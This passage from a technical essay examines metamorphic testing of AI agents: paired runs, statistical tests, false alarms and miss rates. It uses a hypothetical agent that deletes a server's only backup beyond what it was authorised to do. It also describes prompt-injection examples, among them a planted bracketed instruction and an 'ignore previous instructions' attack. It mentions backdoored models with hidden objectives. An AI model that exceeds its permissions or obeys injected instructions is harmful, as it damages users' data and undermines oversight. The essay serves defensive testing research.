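AgentSentry leads partly because, after an alarm, it removes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue. When Zhang and colleagues made it stop the run instead, attack success on a set of office tasks remained at zero, but task success fell from 92% to 55%. MELON's low task success is therefore partly a result of stopping runs, and is a poor measure of how well its comparison detects attacks. This loss of task success doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to find unsafe runs.

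These comparisons come from teams testing their own method against competitors, and the results don't transfer well between papers. Zhu and colleagues counted nine false alarms for MELON on the 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues counted 23. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions got past MELON in 1.27% of cases in Zhu and colleagues' original paper and 7.26% in He and colleagues' later one. *MetaPI*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still includes MELON in its tests of defences.

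Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than these fixed attacks do. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded 82% of the time against MELON and 7% of the time against AttriGuard.

### Adding the attack

*ASSURE* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests AI-powered browser extensions by planting hostile text and checking whether an extension's behaviour changes. It calls these checks security-boundary relations. They are invariance relations, but they target the same failure as MELON.

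One writing assistant received a paragraph about the economic impact of climate change with an instruction in brackets. It followed the instruction and suggested replacing the paragraph with a claim that climate change is a hoax. In another test, a web page contained a visible statement that scientists agree about the human causes of climate change and a hidden sentence denying this. The extension included both claims in its summary.

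Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on each of six extensions, including 200 of these tests. They report 202 security issues in the four extensions that summarise pages or help with writing, and did not apply the security check to the two translators. (The paper gives a total of 531 issues of all kinds, but its breakdown adds up to 638.) The security check looks for changes in behaviour, but it also matches outputs against a list of known signs of manipulation, which is a rule about single runs. The 202 issues are therefore not all evidence for the metamorphic comparison.

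The results concern security, but an extension that suggests a bad sentence is much less dangerous than an agent that can send money. The approach also tests only attacks that somebody thought to write, whereas MELON can flag an instruction nobody anticipated, as long as the agent carries it out through a tool call.

### Permissions and prohibitions

These methods would probably not flag the deleted backup in the disk-space example. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agent would have deleted nothing if the user hadn't asked for space. The deletion depended on the user's request but still went beyond what the user had authorised.

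To catch this, the tester has to remove something more specific than the whole request, such as a sentence saying that the database administrator has approved deleting old backups. The tester could also replace the administrator with a trainee who has no authority to approve the deletion. If the agent still deletes the backups instead of leaving them alone or asking, it evidently wasn't relying on the approval.

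There seem to be no published tests of relations like these on agents, so what follows is reasoning about how they would work.

The relation is valid only if the action requires approval. If company policy lets any engineer delete backups older than a year, the agent can rightly delete them with or without approval. The tester has to know the policy, just as they have to know that a change is harmless when testing an invariance relation. The source run must also contain the deletion. If the agent left the backups alone even with approval, the tester can't tell from the follow-up run whether the missing approval is what stops it.

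Removing any mention of a permission is also different from saying it has been revoked. An agent that deletes backups when nobody mentions approval may have made a careless assumption. If it deletes them after reading that the administrator has withdrawn approval, it has ignored a direct statement, which is worse. Both versions are worth testing, because an agent that stops when approval is withdrawn may still delete the backups when approval isn't mentioned.

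The tester should change what the agent is told and leave its technical access unchanged. If the tester also removes the right to delete files, any attempted deletion will fail, and the server's final state will look safe whatever the agent decides. Only the attempted tool calls can then reveal a violation.

A prohibition works in the opposite direction. The tester adds "don't delete anything in the backup folder" and checks that a deletion in the source run disappears in the follow-up run. A simple rule applied to the follow-up run alone can detect a deletion in a folder that the user has declared off limits. The source run is mainly useful for confirming that the test was meaningful, because it shows that the agent would have deleted something there without the prohibition.

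The relation should require more than just some change in behaviour. In the robot tests by Valle and colleagues, the arm's path had to differ when the instruction became "don't pick the apple", so an arm that knocked the apple off the table could pass. Similarly, an agent told not to delete backups might move them to the temporary folder and then empty that folder. The relation should therefore specify the effect that must disappear, here the loss of the backups, and not just the command that first caused it.

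The agent shouldn't overreact to the prohibition either. If it also refuses to clear the caches, the archive is safe but the disk is still full. A tester can combine the dependence relation with an invariance relation to catch both an agent that ignores the prohibition and one that overreacts to it. The backups must now survive, and the agent must still delete the temporary files it was free to delete before.

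Permission can also change partway through a run. If the user writes "stop, keep the old backups" after the agent has deleted two of five, those two deletions are not violations, and the relation applies only to what comes after the message. But if the agent has started a background job that is still deleting the other three, it has to cancel the job, so the relation must require an extra action and not just an end to new calls.

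## When does a difference between two runs mean that something is wrong?

Suppose an agent deletes the only backup when a request is worded one way but not when it is worded another way. The wording may have caused the difference, but so may chance, because agents often act differently when they repeat the same task. A less dramatic difference may be in something that has no bearing on safety. The relation may also not hold for this task, in which case the agent was right to act differently.

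### Disagreement by chance

If an agent performs a harmful action in 20% of its runs on a task, however the tester words it, two runs will often differ by chance. Suppose the tester runs the task once with the original wording and once with a new one. The probability that only the original run is harmful is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that only the reworded run is harmful is the same. So the two runs disagree 32% of the time, even though the wording has no effect.

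In general, let p be the probability of the action in the source run and q its probability in the follow-up run. If the runs are independent, they disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The formula applies to any yes-or-no feature of a run. If the feature is harmless, such as whether the agent cleared the package cache, every disagreement is a false alarm. If the feature is harmful, each disagreeing pair contains an unsafe run, but it would be a mistake to blame the wording for it.

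The share of disagreeing pairs is also a poor measure of how a new wording changes the harm rate. If the original wording has a harm rate of 20%, two runs of it are expected to disagree 32% of the time. Pairing it with a wording whose harm rate is 30% raises disagreement only to 38%, and pairing it with one whose harm rate is 10% lowers disagreement to 26%. If the original wording's harm rate is 50%, expected disagreement is 50% whatever the new wording's rate is. It's better to run each wording many times and compare the two harm rates.

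The tester has to do this separately for each task. An agent that always causes harm on a fifth of its tasks and never on the others also has an overall harm rate of 20%, but repeated runs of the same task never differ in whether they cause harm.

Repeating the unchanged task as a control shows how much runs differ by chance. There is evidence that the wording matters only if the reworded runs differ from the original runs by more than the original runs differ from each other. The catalogue of relations that Cho and colleagues collected includes "no transformation", which requires the same answer to the same input. The control is still needed when the model's deliberate randomness is turned off. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can vary even when a model always picks the most probable next word, because of details of the software and hardware it runs on.

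Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, build the control into a statistical test for whole trajectories. They choose a measure of similarity k between two trajectories, with 1 for identical ones, and calculate

average k of two original runs + average k of two changed runs − 2 × average k of one original and one changed run.

If pairs of original runs, pairs of changed runs and mixed pairs all have an average similarity of 0.7, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.7) = 0. The agent varies a lot, but the change made no difference that this measure can detect. If the average for mixed pairs is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.4. Raj and colleagues average this result over many tasks and test whether the average is above zero.

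The calculation needs at least two original runs of each task, but the paper mentions only one when describing its experiments. The experiments cover software engineering, data transformation and function calling, so they concern reliability, not safety.

Their separate test for final outputs starts from the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent. An agent whose outputs vary harmlessly will fail it, so it can't distinguish the effect of a change from chance.

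### How many runs does it take?

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) describes a tool for testing whether an agent has become worse after someone changes its instructions, tools or model. Its statistical methods also apply when a tester changes the task instead.

AgentAssay runs the agent many times and calculates a confidence interval for its success rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above a required rate, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. It would pass with 180 successes in 200 runs.

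Safety standards are usually stricter than 85%. If 99% of runs must be safe, an agent passes under the same interval only after 381 runs with no harmful ones.

Comparing two wordings takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose the original wording leads to harm in 10% of runs and the new one in 20%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting an increase that isn't there and a 10% risk of missing a real one. The number of runs needed for each wording is

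n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to these two risks. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the square is about 8.57 and the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so n comes to 215. That makes 430 runs in all.

This is Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions of an agent, applied to harm instead of success. Another formula in the report, which also allows for a change in the opposite direction but uses the starting rate for both versions, gives 190. Yet Bhardwaj puts the requirement at about 100. That is too low for comparing two versions, though it would be roughly right for comparing one agent with a fixed standard, where only one rate is unknown.

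AgentAssay also requires the observed rates to differ by at least a chosen minimum before it reports a failure. If the minimum is ten points and the true difference is exactly ten points, the observed difference will be below the minimum about half the time. The chance of detection is then about 50% however many runs the tester does, not the 90% that Bhardwaj states.

Rare harms take many more runs to compare, about 2,500 of each wording to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing one relation on one task would cost $2,150 to $6,450 even for the ten-point difference, which takes 430 runs.

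Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the question is whether an agent still succeeds in 90% of its runs or has dropped to 80%. A success is 8/9 as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, while a failure is twice as likely. The tester multiplies these ratios together as the results come in. With the same two risks as before, the agent passes the test when the product falls below about 0.105 and fails it when the product reaches 18. It therefore passes if its first 20 runs all succeed, and fails if its first five runs all fail.

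By the formulas in the report, the test takes about 54 runs on average whichever of the two rates is true, though Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34. In the experiments it took 22 runs every time, because every run had succeeded and the test could stop at about the earliest possible point. An agent with occasional failures would need more runs.

The more relations a tester checks, the more likely a spurious result becomes. If a tester checks 50 true relations on a faultless agent, each with a 5% risk of a spurious result, the chance of at least one is 92% if the checks are independent. AgentAssay therefore applies stricter thresholds when there are many tests. Repeated runs may not be independent either. Some providers store a model's reply and send it again when they receive the same request, which makes the agent look steadier than it is. A provider may also update the model during the experiment.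 Alternating between the original and changed tasks at least spreads the effect of such an update over both.

### What AgentAssay's trials tested

Bhardwaj's main way of saving money is to summarise each trajectory as a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers. They include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its final output was, whether it met errors and recovered, and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs.

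Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while the success rate had none. But the success rate was 100% throughout, and Bhardwaj had not deliberately made any agent worse, so we don't know how many of the detected changes mattered. Some may have been false alarms. Experiments with planted faults were still in preparation. The fingerprint also leaves out which files an agent deleted, so the harmful and harmless runs in the disk-space example could have identical fingerprints.

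AgentAssay defines four families of relations for agents:

- Permutation relations require the result to stay the same when the tester reorders the retrieved documents or the available tools.
- Perturbation relations require the verdict to survive a little noise in the input, and forbid a better average score on a harder task.
- Composition relations concern chains of agents. If one agent passes on a correct result, the next must usually produce a correct one too, and replacing an agent with an equivalent one must not change the verdict.
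- Oracle relations require the output to follow a given format, respect the stated constraints, and stay the same if the agent processes it again.

Some of these rules are not metamorphic relations in the sense used here. A tester can check format or constraints from a single run, and the rule about passing on correct results needs a way to judge correctness. But the rule about processing something twice might be useful for safety. If an agent has already brought a disk below 80% full at a user's request, it should delete nothing when the user repeats the request.

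The 7,605 runs hardly tested these relations. One of the seven configurations in the first phase, with 750 runs, was for metamorphic analysis, but Bhardwaj reports no violation rates. The results for that phase are mainly token counts, costs and response times. Runs averaged between 106 and 561 tokens, depending on the model, so the tasks must have been much shorter than clearing a server's disk. The evidence is about task success and variation in behaviour, and the success rates came from checking each run.

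Bhardwaj also proposes checking relations on stored trajectories, without running the agent again. This works only if the store already holds runs on both versions of the task from the same starting state, and ordinary logs rarely contain such pairs.

A more useful proposal is to compare how often an agent violates a relation before and after an update. Chance and bad paraphrases should cause roughly as many violations both times, so a clear increase suggests that something about the agent has changed.

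### What should the tester compare?

The number of false alarms also depends on which part of the trajectory the tester compares. The table uses the disk-space example again, in which one run deletes temporary files and the other may delete the only backup of the database.

| What the tester compares | Harmless difference it would flag | Harm it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the final message | "Freed 30 GB" in one run, "The disk has room again" in the other | The deleted backup, if both runs end with the same report |
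| Sequence of tool calls, without their arguments | One run lists the directories twice | The deleted backup, if both runs list, delete and report in that order |
| State-changing calls, with their arguments | One run empties a folder with a single command, the other file by file | A backup lost through a call that the tester took to be read-only, such as a disk check that also deletes damaged files |
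| Final state of the disk | The runs cleared different worthless caches | A copy of the database that the agent uploaded to a public website |
| Safety predicate: did an only backup disappear? | The runs deleted different archives, and one had a second copy that the check couldn't see | Deleted temporary files that a running job still needed |

Comparing text is the worst choice here because it produces many false alarms and can still miss the harm. Comparing plain lists of tool names is not much better. Raj and colleagues compare trajectories by how often the agent used each action and by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence into the other. If two runs both list, delete and report, but one deletes temporary files and the other deletes an archive, both measures are zero unless the tester counts the two deletions as separate actions.

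Including the arguments solves that problem but creates another, since two commands can look different and do the same thing. The tester has to decide which arguments matter. MELON, for example, compares the recipients of emails but ignores the wording.

For an agent that works on a server, the final state is probably the best thing to compare first, because it shows what happened to the files. It misses anything that left the server, so the tester should also compare outgoing messages and uploads. It also misses temporary harm. If an agent deletes a table of customer orders and restores it ten minutes later, the final state may be correct even though customers couldn't order anything during those ten minutes.

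A coarser comparison, such as comparing only the directories in which the agent deleted something, produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. If the old archive and a worthless log are in the same directory, the tester won't see which one the agent deleted.

A person has to decide which differences between runs are harmless, because repeated runs can only show how often a feature varies. A program that learns to ignore whatever varies between repeats will correctly leave out timestamps, which differ every time. But if the agent deletes the backup in one repeat out of five, the program will also learn to ignore changes to the backup folder, and the test will miss the deletion it should detect.

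Raj and colleagues also propose giving more weight to differences late in a trajectory, because an agent is often still exploring at the start. This makes sense for reliability but could be misleading for safety, because an agent can delete an archive in its third step and then match the other run exactly for the next forty.

A comparison can also be too strict because the tester has assumed a requirement that the task doesn't state. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models write software tests, gives the example of a sorting program. Two items with the same sorting key may appear in either order unless the specification sets one, so a test that accepts only one order would reject a correct program that produces the other. The survey recommends checking both that a test detects faults and that it accepts permitted behaviour. For an agent,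 the equivalent would be to collect several acceptable ways of freeing the disk and check that the comparison doesn't flag any pair of them.

### Relations that are not true

If a relation is untrue, more runs don't help. The agent may have a good reason to break it every time, and the tester will only become more confident in a wrong verdict.

The relations for relaxations had a proof, but most relations don't. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical models written by a language model, notes that testers guess relations, extract them from data or crowdsource them, so their validity is uncertain. It describes optimisation as a rare exception, because an unlimited number of relations can be derived and proved mathematically. Agents that handle emails and files have no comparable source of proven relations.

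Even experts misjudge whether a change preserves meaning when the rules are exact. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined changes to program code that should leave its behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. The researchers checked the original implementations of 39 transformations from four earlier publications by hand and found that 23 changed what the code did. The idea behind a transformation may have been sound and only its implementation faulty, but a tester who used it would have got the same false alarms. Reading the code can at least settle the question for a program, but whether "clear out the old files" means the same as "delete the files we no longer need" is a matter of judgement.

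Writing relations by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to propose them. Early attempts relied on what a model had learned about well-known software, and *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this doesn't work well for systems the model has never seen, such as a company's private tools. *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a large empirical study of the question.

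Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, give detailed figures on how many proposals survive checking. They worked on fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with huge numbers of generated inputs, usually to see whether it crashes. Three language models read the documentation and source code of ten widely used software libraries and proposed 3,475 relations. Qian and colleagues then filtered the proposals as follows:

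1. A program removed near-duplicates, which left 3,318 relations.
2. Two of the researchers read each of these and kept it only if both agreed that it applied to the library. This left 2,685, or 77% of the original proposals.
3. The language models turned the relations into 12,351 test programs. If one didn't compile, the model saw the error message and tried again, with at most five compilations in total. Of these programs, 10,607 compiled.
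4. Each remaining program ran on sample inputs and then on generated ones for five minutes. Qian and colleagues discarded it if it reached too little of the library's code or crashed in more than 0.01% of executions. This left 6,228, about half of the test programs.

The share of relations that passed the human check ranged from 68% to 90% across libraries and from 71% to 83% across models. The choice of prompt made almost no difference. All three models are now well behind the best ones, so newer models would probably do better.

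The surviving programs found 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour sessions, compared with two for the original tests. All but 62 were failed assertions, the kind of crash that a broken relation produces, but Qian and colleagues do not report how many revealed real faults.

Qian and colleagues describe a metamorphic relation that caused false alarms. A model had proposed that adding blank space to the end of a file in YAML, a common format for settings, should not change how a program reads it. The relation seemed obvious, and both researchers had accepted it. The test program then crashed 141 times, always because of this relation. Trailing space is part of the text in some YAML text blocks, so the crashes came from a mistake in the relation and not from a bug in the library. The researchers asked ChatGPT to restrict the relation to files that end with a line break. That removed the original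 pattern of false alarms, but another three hours of fuzzing produced 162 crashes, and they concluded that they had solved only part of the problem.

This study concerns ordinary software, not safety, and one of its filters would be dangerous to copy for agents. Nearly 99% of the programs that failed the short trial did so because they crashed too often. Qian and colleagues reasonably assumed that a mature library doesn't break a true relation in one run out of 10,000. An agent may well do harm in 20% of its runs, and the same filter would discard any relation that revealed the harm.

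A tester could instead try each proposed relation on pairs of runs that people have already judged safe. A relation that flags many of these pairs is either untrue or too strict. This requires some labelled trajectories, but the tester can reuse them for every new relation.

A relation must also be able to detect faults. Testers can measure this by planting faults in the agent, and AgentAssay includes several kinds, such as dropping an instruction, removing a tool or cutting off part of the input. In the disk-space example, a tester could delete the instruction to check for a second copy before removing an archive, then see whether the agent violates the relation more often. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, nobody has yet shown on a large scale that tests that detect planted faults in agents also detect natural ones.

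Leaving the whole check to a language model would be risky. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), human experts and a GPT model both scored relations that GPT-4 had proposed for three simple programs that computed a sine, a sum and a shortest path. The model consistently gave full marks for correctness, but the experts did not. The human and model scores were much closer on whether the relations applied generally.

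A relation can also be wrong because its source was faulty. Liang and colleagues warn that a description generated from faulty code can contain the same fault, even if whoever writes the test never sees the code. Similarly, if a language model reads logs in which an agent always deletes the oldest archive first, it may propose this order as a requirement. The agent's bad habit would then count as correct behavior.

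### Which run was at fault?

As the disk-space example showed, a broken invariance relation doesn't identify the faulty run. Someone has to judge each run, as Cho and colleagues did in one of their examples. GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and it answered "neutral" to the original version but "entailment" to a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong. The researchers decided that "neutral" was correct because the text didn't show that the man in it was performing, and he could have been playing at home.

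With agents, it is also possible that neither run was at fault, or that both were.

A majority vote among several runs assumes that most runs are safe. If an agent does harm in 20% of its runs, most runs in a group of five will be safe 94% of the time. If it does harm in 60% of them, most runs in the group will be harmful 68% of the time. The run that disagrees with the majority may then be the only one in which the agent stopped to check whether the archive had a second copy.

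A directional relation can help identify which run is at fault. If the agent completes the harder version of a task safely but does damage on the easier one, the run on the easier version is at fault, because the agent could have avoided the damage. The other run may still contain mistakes, but the tester knows which run to examine first. This requires a check that recognises the damage. Without one, a directional relation can't identify the faulty run, as in the bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues.

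With a dependence relation, which run is faulty depends on what the tester removed. If the tester removes the approval and the agent still deletes the old backups, the follow-up run is the faulty one, because only the deletion in that run was unauthorised.

MELON instead looks for the problem in the source run. It deliberately prompts the model in the masked follow-up run to follow any instructions it finds, so carrying out an attacker's instruction there is not a fault. Being about to do the same thing in the source run, while working for the user, suggests a problem.

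Knowing which run is faulty doesn't always explain the fault. A tester can line up the two sequences of tool calls, but the most visible difference between them may not be where the agent went wrong. In the safe run, the agent might look for a second copy of the archive, find none, and move on to the temporary files. In the harmful run, it skips that check and deletes the archive. The deletion is easier to spot, but the agent's mistake was skipping the check.

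## What unsafe behaviour does the method miss?

Rewording a request won't reveal that an agent deletes the only backup if it does so under every wording. All the runs end the same way, so the invariance relation holds. The same problem arises with the routine that returns exactly half the true sine for every input.

### Agents that do the same harm every time

Suppose an agent does a certain kind of harm with probability p in each run, whatever the wording, and the tester compares one source run with k follow-up runs. The relation holds only if all k + 1 runs are harmful or all are safe. If the runs are independent, the chance that they don't all agree is

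1 − p^(k+1) − (1 − p)^(k+1).

With k = 1 this is the chance that a single pair disagrees. The table gives the results for four follow-up runs.

| Probability of harm in each run | Chance of a disagreement | Chance that all five runs are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 90% | 41% | 59% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% |

The chance of a disagreement is 5% in both the first row and the last. When the agent does harm in 1% of runs, the five runs usually agree because all of them are safe, so the tester has missed no unsafe trajectory. When it does harm in 99% of runs, they usually agree because all of them are harmful, and the tester records a pass. The test therefore works better on an erratic agent than on one that is reliably dangerous. To have a 90% chance of seeing even one safe run from an agent that does harm 99% of the time, the tester needs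 230 runs.

Real runs of a task are also not independent, because they share the same model, the same files and often the same misleading clue, such as a folder of backups called "old". Suppose an agent does harm in every run on 80% of its tasks and in half its runs on the rest, for an average of 90%. Five runs of a randomly chosen task then disagree only 19% of the time, not the 41% that the formula gives for a 90% harm rate. Any variation in the harm rate between tasks makes disagreement less likely than the formula predicts from the average.

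Tools that use disagreement to detect attacks have the same weakness. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* describes JailGuard, which alters a prompt in several ways and treats diverging responses as a sign of an attack. JailGuard would miss an attack that works on every altered version, because the responses would not diverge.

A directional relation also misses an agent that always destroys the backup, because the agent does no more harm on the easier task than on the harder one. A dependence relation can sometimes catch such an agent. If the relation requires the agent's behaviour to change with the administrator's approval, an agent that deletes the backup with or without approval violates it. But the tester has to suspect that approval matters before writing such a relation.

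### How often do agents fail consistently?

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides the best evidence on agents. Four models attempted each of 200 questions ten times, and the questions required them to search for documents and combine facts from them. The study concerns task success, not safety, and it repeated unchanged tasks instead of applying metamorphic relations. It used the known answers to identify failed runs.

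Disagreement between runs was a useful warning sign. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, its answers were right 41% to 65% of the time. The gap is partly due to hard questions, which cause both disagreement and mistakes. The next table shows how well disagreement detected failures, using the measure that worked best for each model.

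| Model | Average number of different action sequences in ten runs | Share of failures flagged | Share of flagged tasks that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 64% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 54% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 50% | 45% |

Even with ten runs per task, between a third and a half of the failures went unflagged. Taking a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes that lead an agent down the same wrong path in run after run.

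Claude was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors were on tasks where it used at most two action sequences, compared with 25% of Llama's. Some of these errors were marking mistakes, since about 30% of the consistent failures on the hardest questions were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Still, the comparison suggests that as agents become more consistent, repeated runs will reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

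Research on hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact, supports the same conclusion. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in 15 random samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

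Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores partly result from the experiment's design, since the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The more telling result is that methods that don't compare answers, such as reading the model's internal signals, also did worse on the self-consistent errors.

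Such errors are more common in some models and tasks than in others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical across ten runs. It proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. For an agent, the drawbacks of this might outweigh the benefits, because the added variation could itself cause harm, and a tester who added it only for the test would be testing a different agent.

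Models often change their answers when tested with enough variation. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), researchers gave models difficult science questions preceded by ten different sets of worked examples, and sampled three answers with each set. The models changed their answer at least once on a large share of the questions. But some agents repeatedly fail the same way, even on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports that the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs of one task, though this was a failure to finish the work rather than a safety failure.

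### Comparing different models

Another remedy is to run a different model on the same task. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore built a detector that combines the internal signals of the answering model with those of a second model reading the answer. When the training and test questions came from the same data set, the detector's score on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

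The detector needs correct answers to learn from, so it doesn't remove the oracle problem. However, a tester could compare two agents' behaviour without any labels. If one agent always deletes the archive and the other never does, somebody should check whether deleting it is safe.

The overlap would probably be higher for agents than for trivia. A question about a date has hundreds of plausible wrong answers, whereas a full disk may offer only three or four large things to delete, and two models could easily pick the same one. Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection to testing a program against independently written versions of itself, because they may all contain the same fault. Two models also have more harmless differences in how they work than two runs of one agent, so comparing them would produce more false alarms.

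### How many faults do relations catch?

Liu and colleagues showed that, in ordinary software, a few varied relations can find nearly as many planted faults as an oracle. Their study covered 99 relations and over 4,700 faulty versions of five programs. Because a tester would notice a crash anyway, they compared how much the relations and the oracle each improved on watching for crashes.

Nineteen of the 99 relations each achieved at least 90% of the improvement on their own, while 14 each achieved less than 10%. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups by similarity. Sets of relations from different groups generally found more faults than random sets of the same size.

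The relations caught many of these faulty programs, even though each was wrong in the same way whenever it ran on the same input, because a bug in matrix multiplication usually distorts different matrices differently. This breaks the expected relation between the outputs. But if an agent deletes the backup under every wording, its error doesn't depend on the wording, so agent tests need other kinds of change, not just more paraphrases. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that good relations make the program execute very differently in the two runs. Moving the archive to another folder, for example, is more likely to alter the agent's path than replacing "free" with "clear".

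METAMON, a tool for finding programs whose behaviour doesn't match their documentation, gives a less encouraging result. Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, describe how it works:

1. It generates tests that record what the program currently does. One faulty program, for instance, returned "ine" where the documentation implied "line", so the test stated that the output should equal "ine".
2. It asks GPT-3.5 five times whether the test agrees with the documentation.
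3. It reverses the test, so that it now states that the output should not equal "ine", and asks five more times.
4. It combines the answers into a score from −1 to 1. The relation requires the model to accept one version of the test and reject the other.

Lee and colleagues evaluated METAMON on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation. Half of the tests were wrong because of planted faults. When METAMON flagged every test with a negative score, it missed just over half of the wrong tests (recall 0.48), and 72% of the tests it flagged were wrong (precision 0.72). Flagging only scores of −0.4 or below raised precision to 0.93 but cut recall to 0.20.

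The precision depends on the even split between correct and wrong tests. At the first setting, METAMON flagged about 18% of the correct tests. If only 1% of the tests had been wrong, roughly 3% of the flagged tests would have been real errors. Unsafe runs are probably a small minority for most agents, so a relation with a similar false-alarm rate would mostly flag safe runs.

It's also unclear how much comparing the two versions of the tests helped. Scores from the original tests alone were little better than guessing, but scores from the reversed tests alone tracked the real errors almost as well as scores from both versions together. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from asking an easier question.

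A relation that requires the model's answer to change can still miss errors. In METAMON's 21 most confident misses, it gave a wrong test a score of at least 0.8, and Lee and colleagues attributed 16 of these to poor reasoning by GPT-3.5. One test wrongly treated a half as smaller than a third, and some of GPT-3.5's answers made the same mistake. A model that makes this mistake consistently will accept the wrong test and reject its reversal, which satisfies the relation. The researchers found that GPT-4 did better on such cases.

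Cho and colleagues ran half a million language-model tests, which can be used to compare kinds of relation. The table gives their rounded figures for four relations on the same four tasks.

| Change to the input | Required effect on the output | Wrong original answers flagged | Right original answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 14% | 6% |
| Paraphrase | None | 23% | 14% |
| Replace words with their opposites | Must change | 38% | 35% |
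| Add a negation | Must change | 46% | 31% |

Paraphrasing flagged more wrong answers than repetition did, and requiring the answer to change flagged more still. The last two relations also flagged about a third of the right answers. Those violations can still be real faults, because the model may have answered only the altered question wrongly. But replacing words with their opposites was almost as likely to flag a right original answer as a wrong one, so a violation of that relation is very weak evidence about the original answer.

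No published study seems to have scored metamorphic relations against agent trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. Zheng and colleagues describe none in their survey. Valle and colleagues compared relations with a ground-truth check in their robot-arm tests, but that check measured whether the arm finished the task. MELON's results cover only planted instructions, and most of the 66 missed attacks its developers analysed worked through the agent's text. Existing labelled trajectories wouldn't be enough for such a study, because a relation also needs a second run of the same agent on a changed task.

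### Planting faults to estimate the miss rate

Until such a study exists, a tester can estimate the miss rate by planting faults, as Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did. The tester could remove the disk-space agent's instruction to look for a second copy and, as a separate fault, describe a command that deletes files permanently as one that moves them to a recycle bin. The tester then confirms that each fault causes harm, applies the relations, and counts how many faults they reveal.

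If the relations reveal 40 of 50 planted faults, the estimated miss rate is 20%, and the true rate for faults like these is probably between 11% and 33%. The estimate depends on which faults the tester chooses to plant. Suppose a reworded request reveals 90% of the faults that cause harm occasionally and none of those that cause it every time. The estimated miss rate would be 10% if the tester planted only occasional faults, and 55% if half the planted faults caused harm every time.

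Researchers have already trained models with planted faults that are harder to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions models with hidden objectives and models whose deceptive behaviour survived safety training. A tester could build an agent the same way, training it to delete backups in every run or only when it encounters a particular file name, and then check whether any metamorphic relation detects the deletions.

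A high miss rate on planted faults would be more conclusive than a low one, because a relation that fails to flag an agent built to delete backups will probably also fail to flag one that learned to delete them on its own.

### Harm that no relation compares

Adding relations helps only if they compare different parts of the agent's behaviour. A tester might write 50 relations that each change the disk-space task and compare which files the agent deletes. All 50 can hold even if the agent also makes the customer database readable by anyone on the internet in half of its runs, because changing a permission doesn't affect which files are deleted.

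The tester should list everything the agent could affect, including permissions, settings, outgoing messages, scheduled jobs and spending, and check that at least one relation compares each item. Comparing complete records of changes to the server would cover most of these items, but it would also pick up many harmless differences. It would still miss harm that leaves no trace on the server, such as an agent persuading the user to turn off the company's backups.

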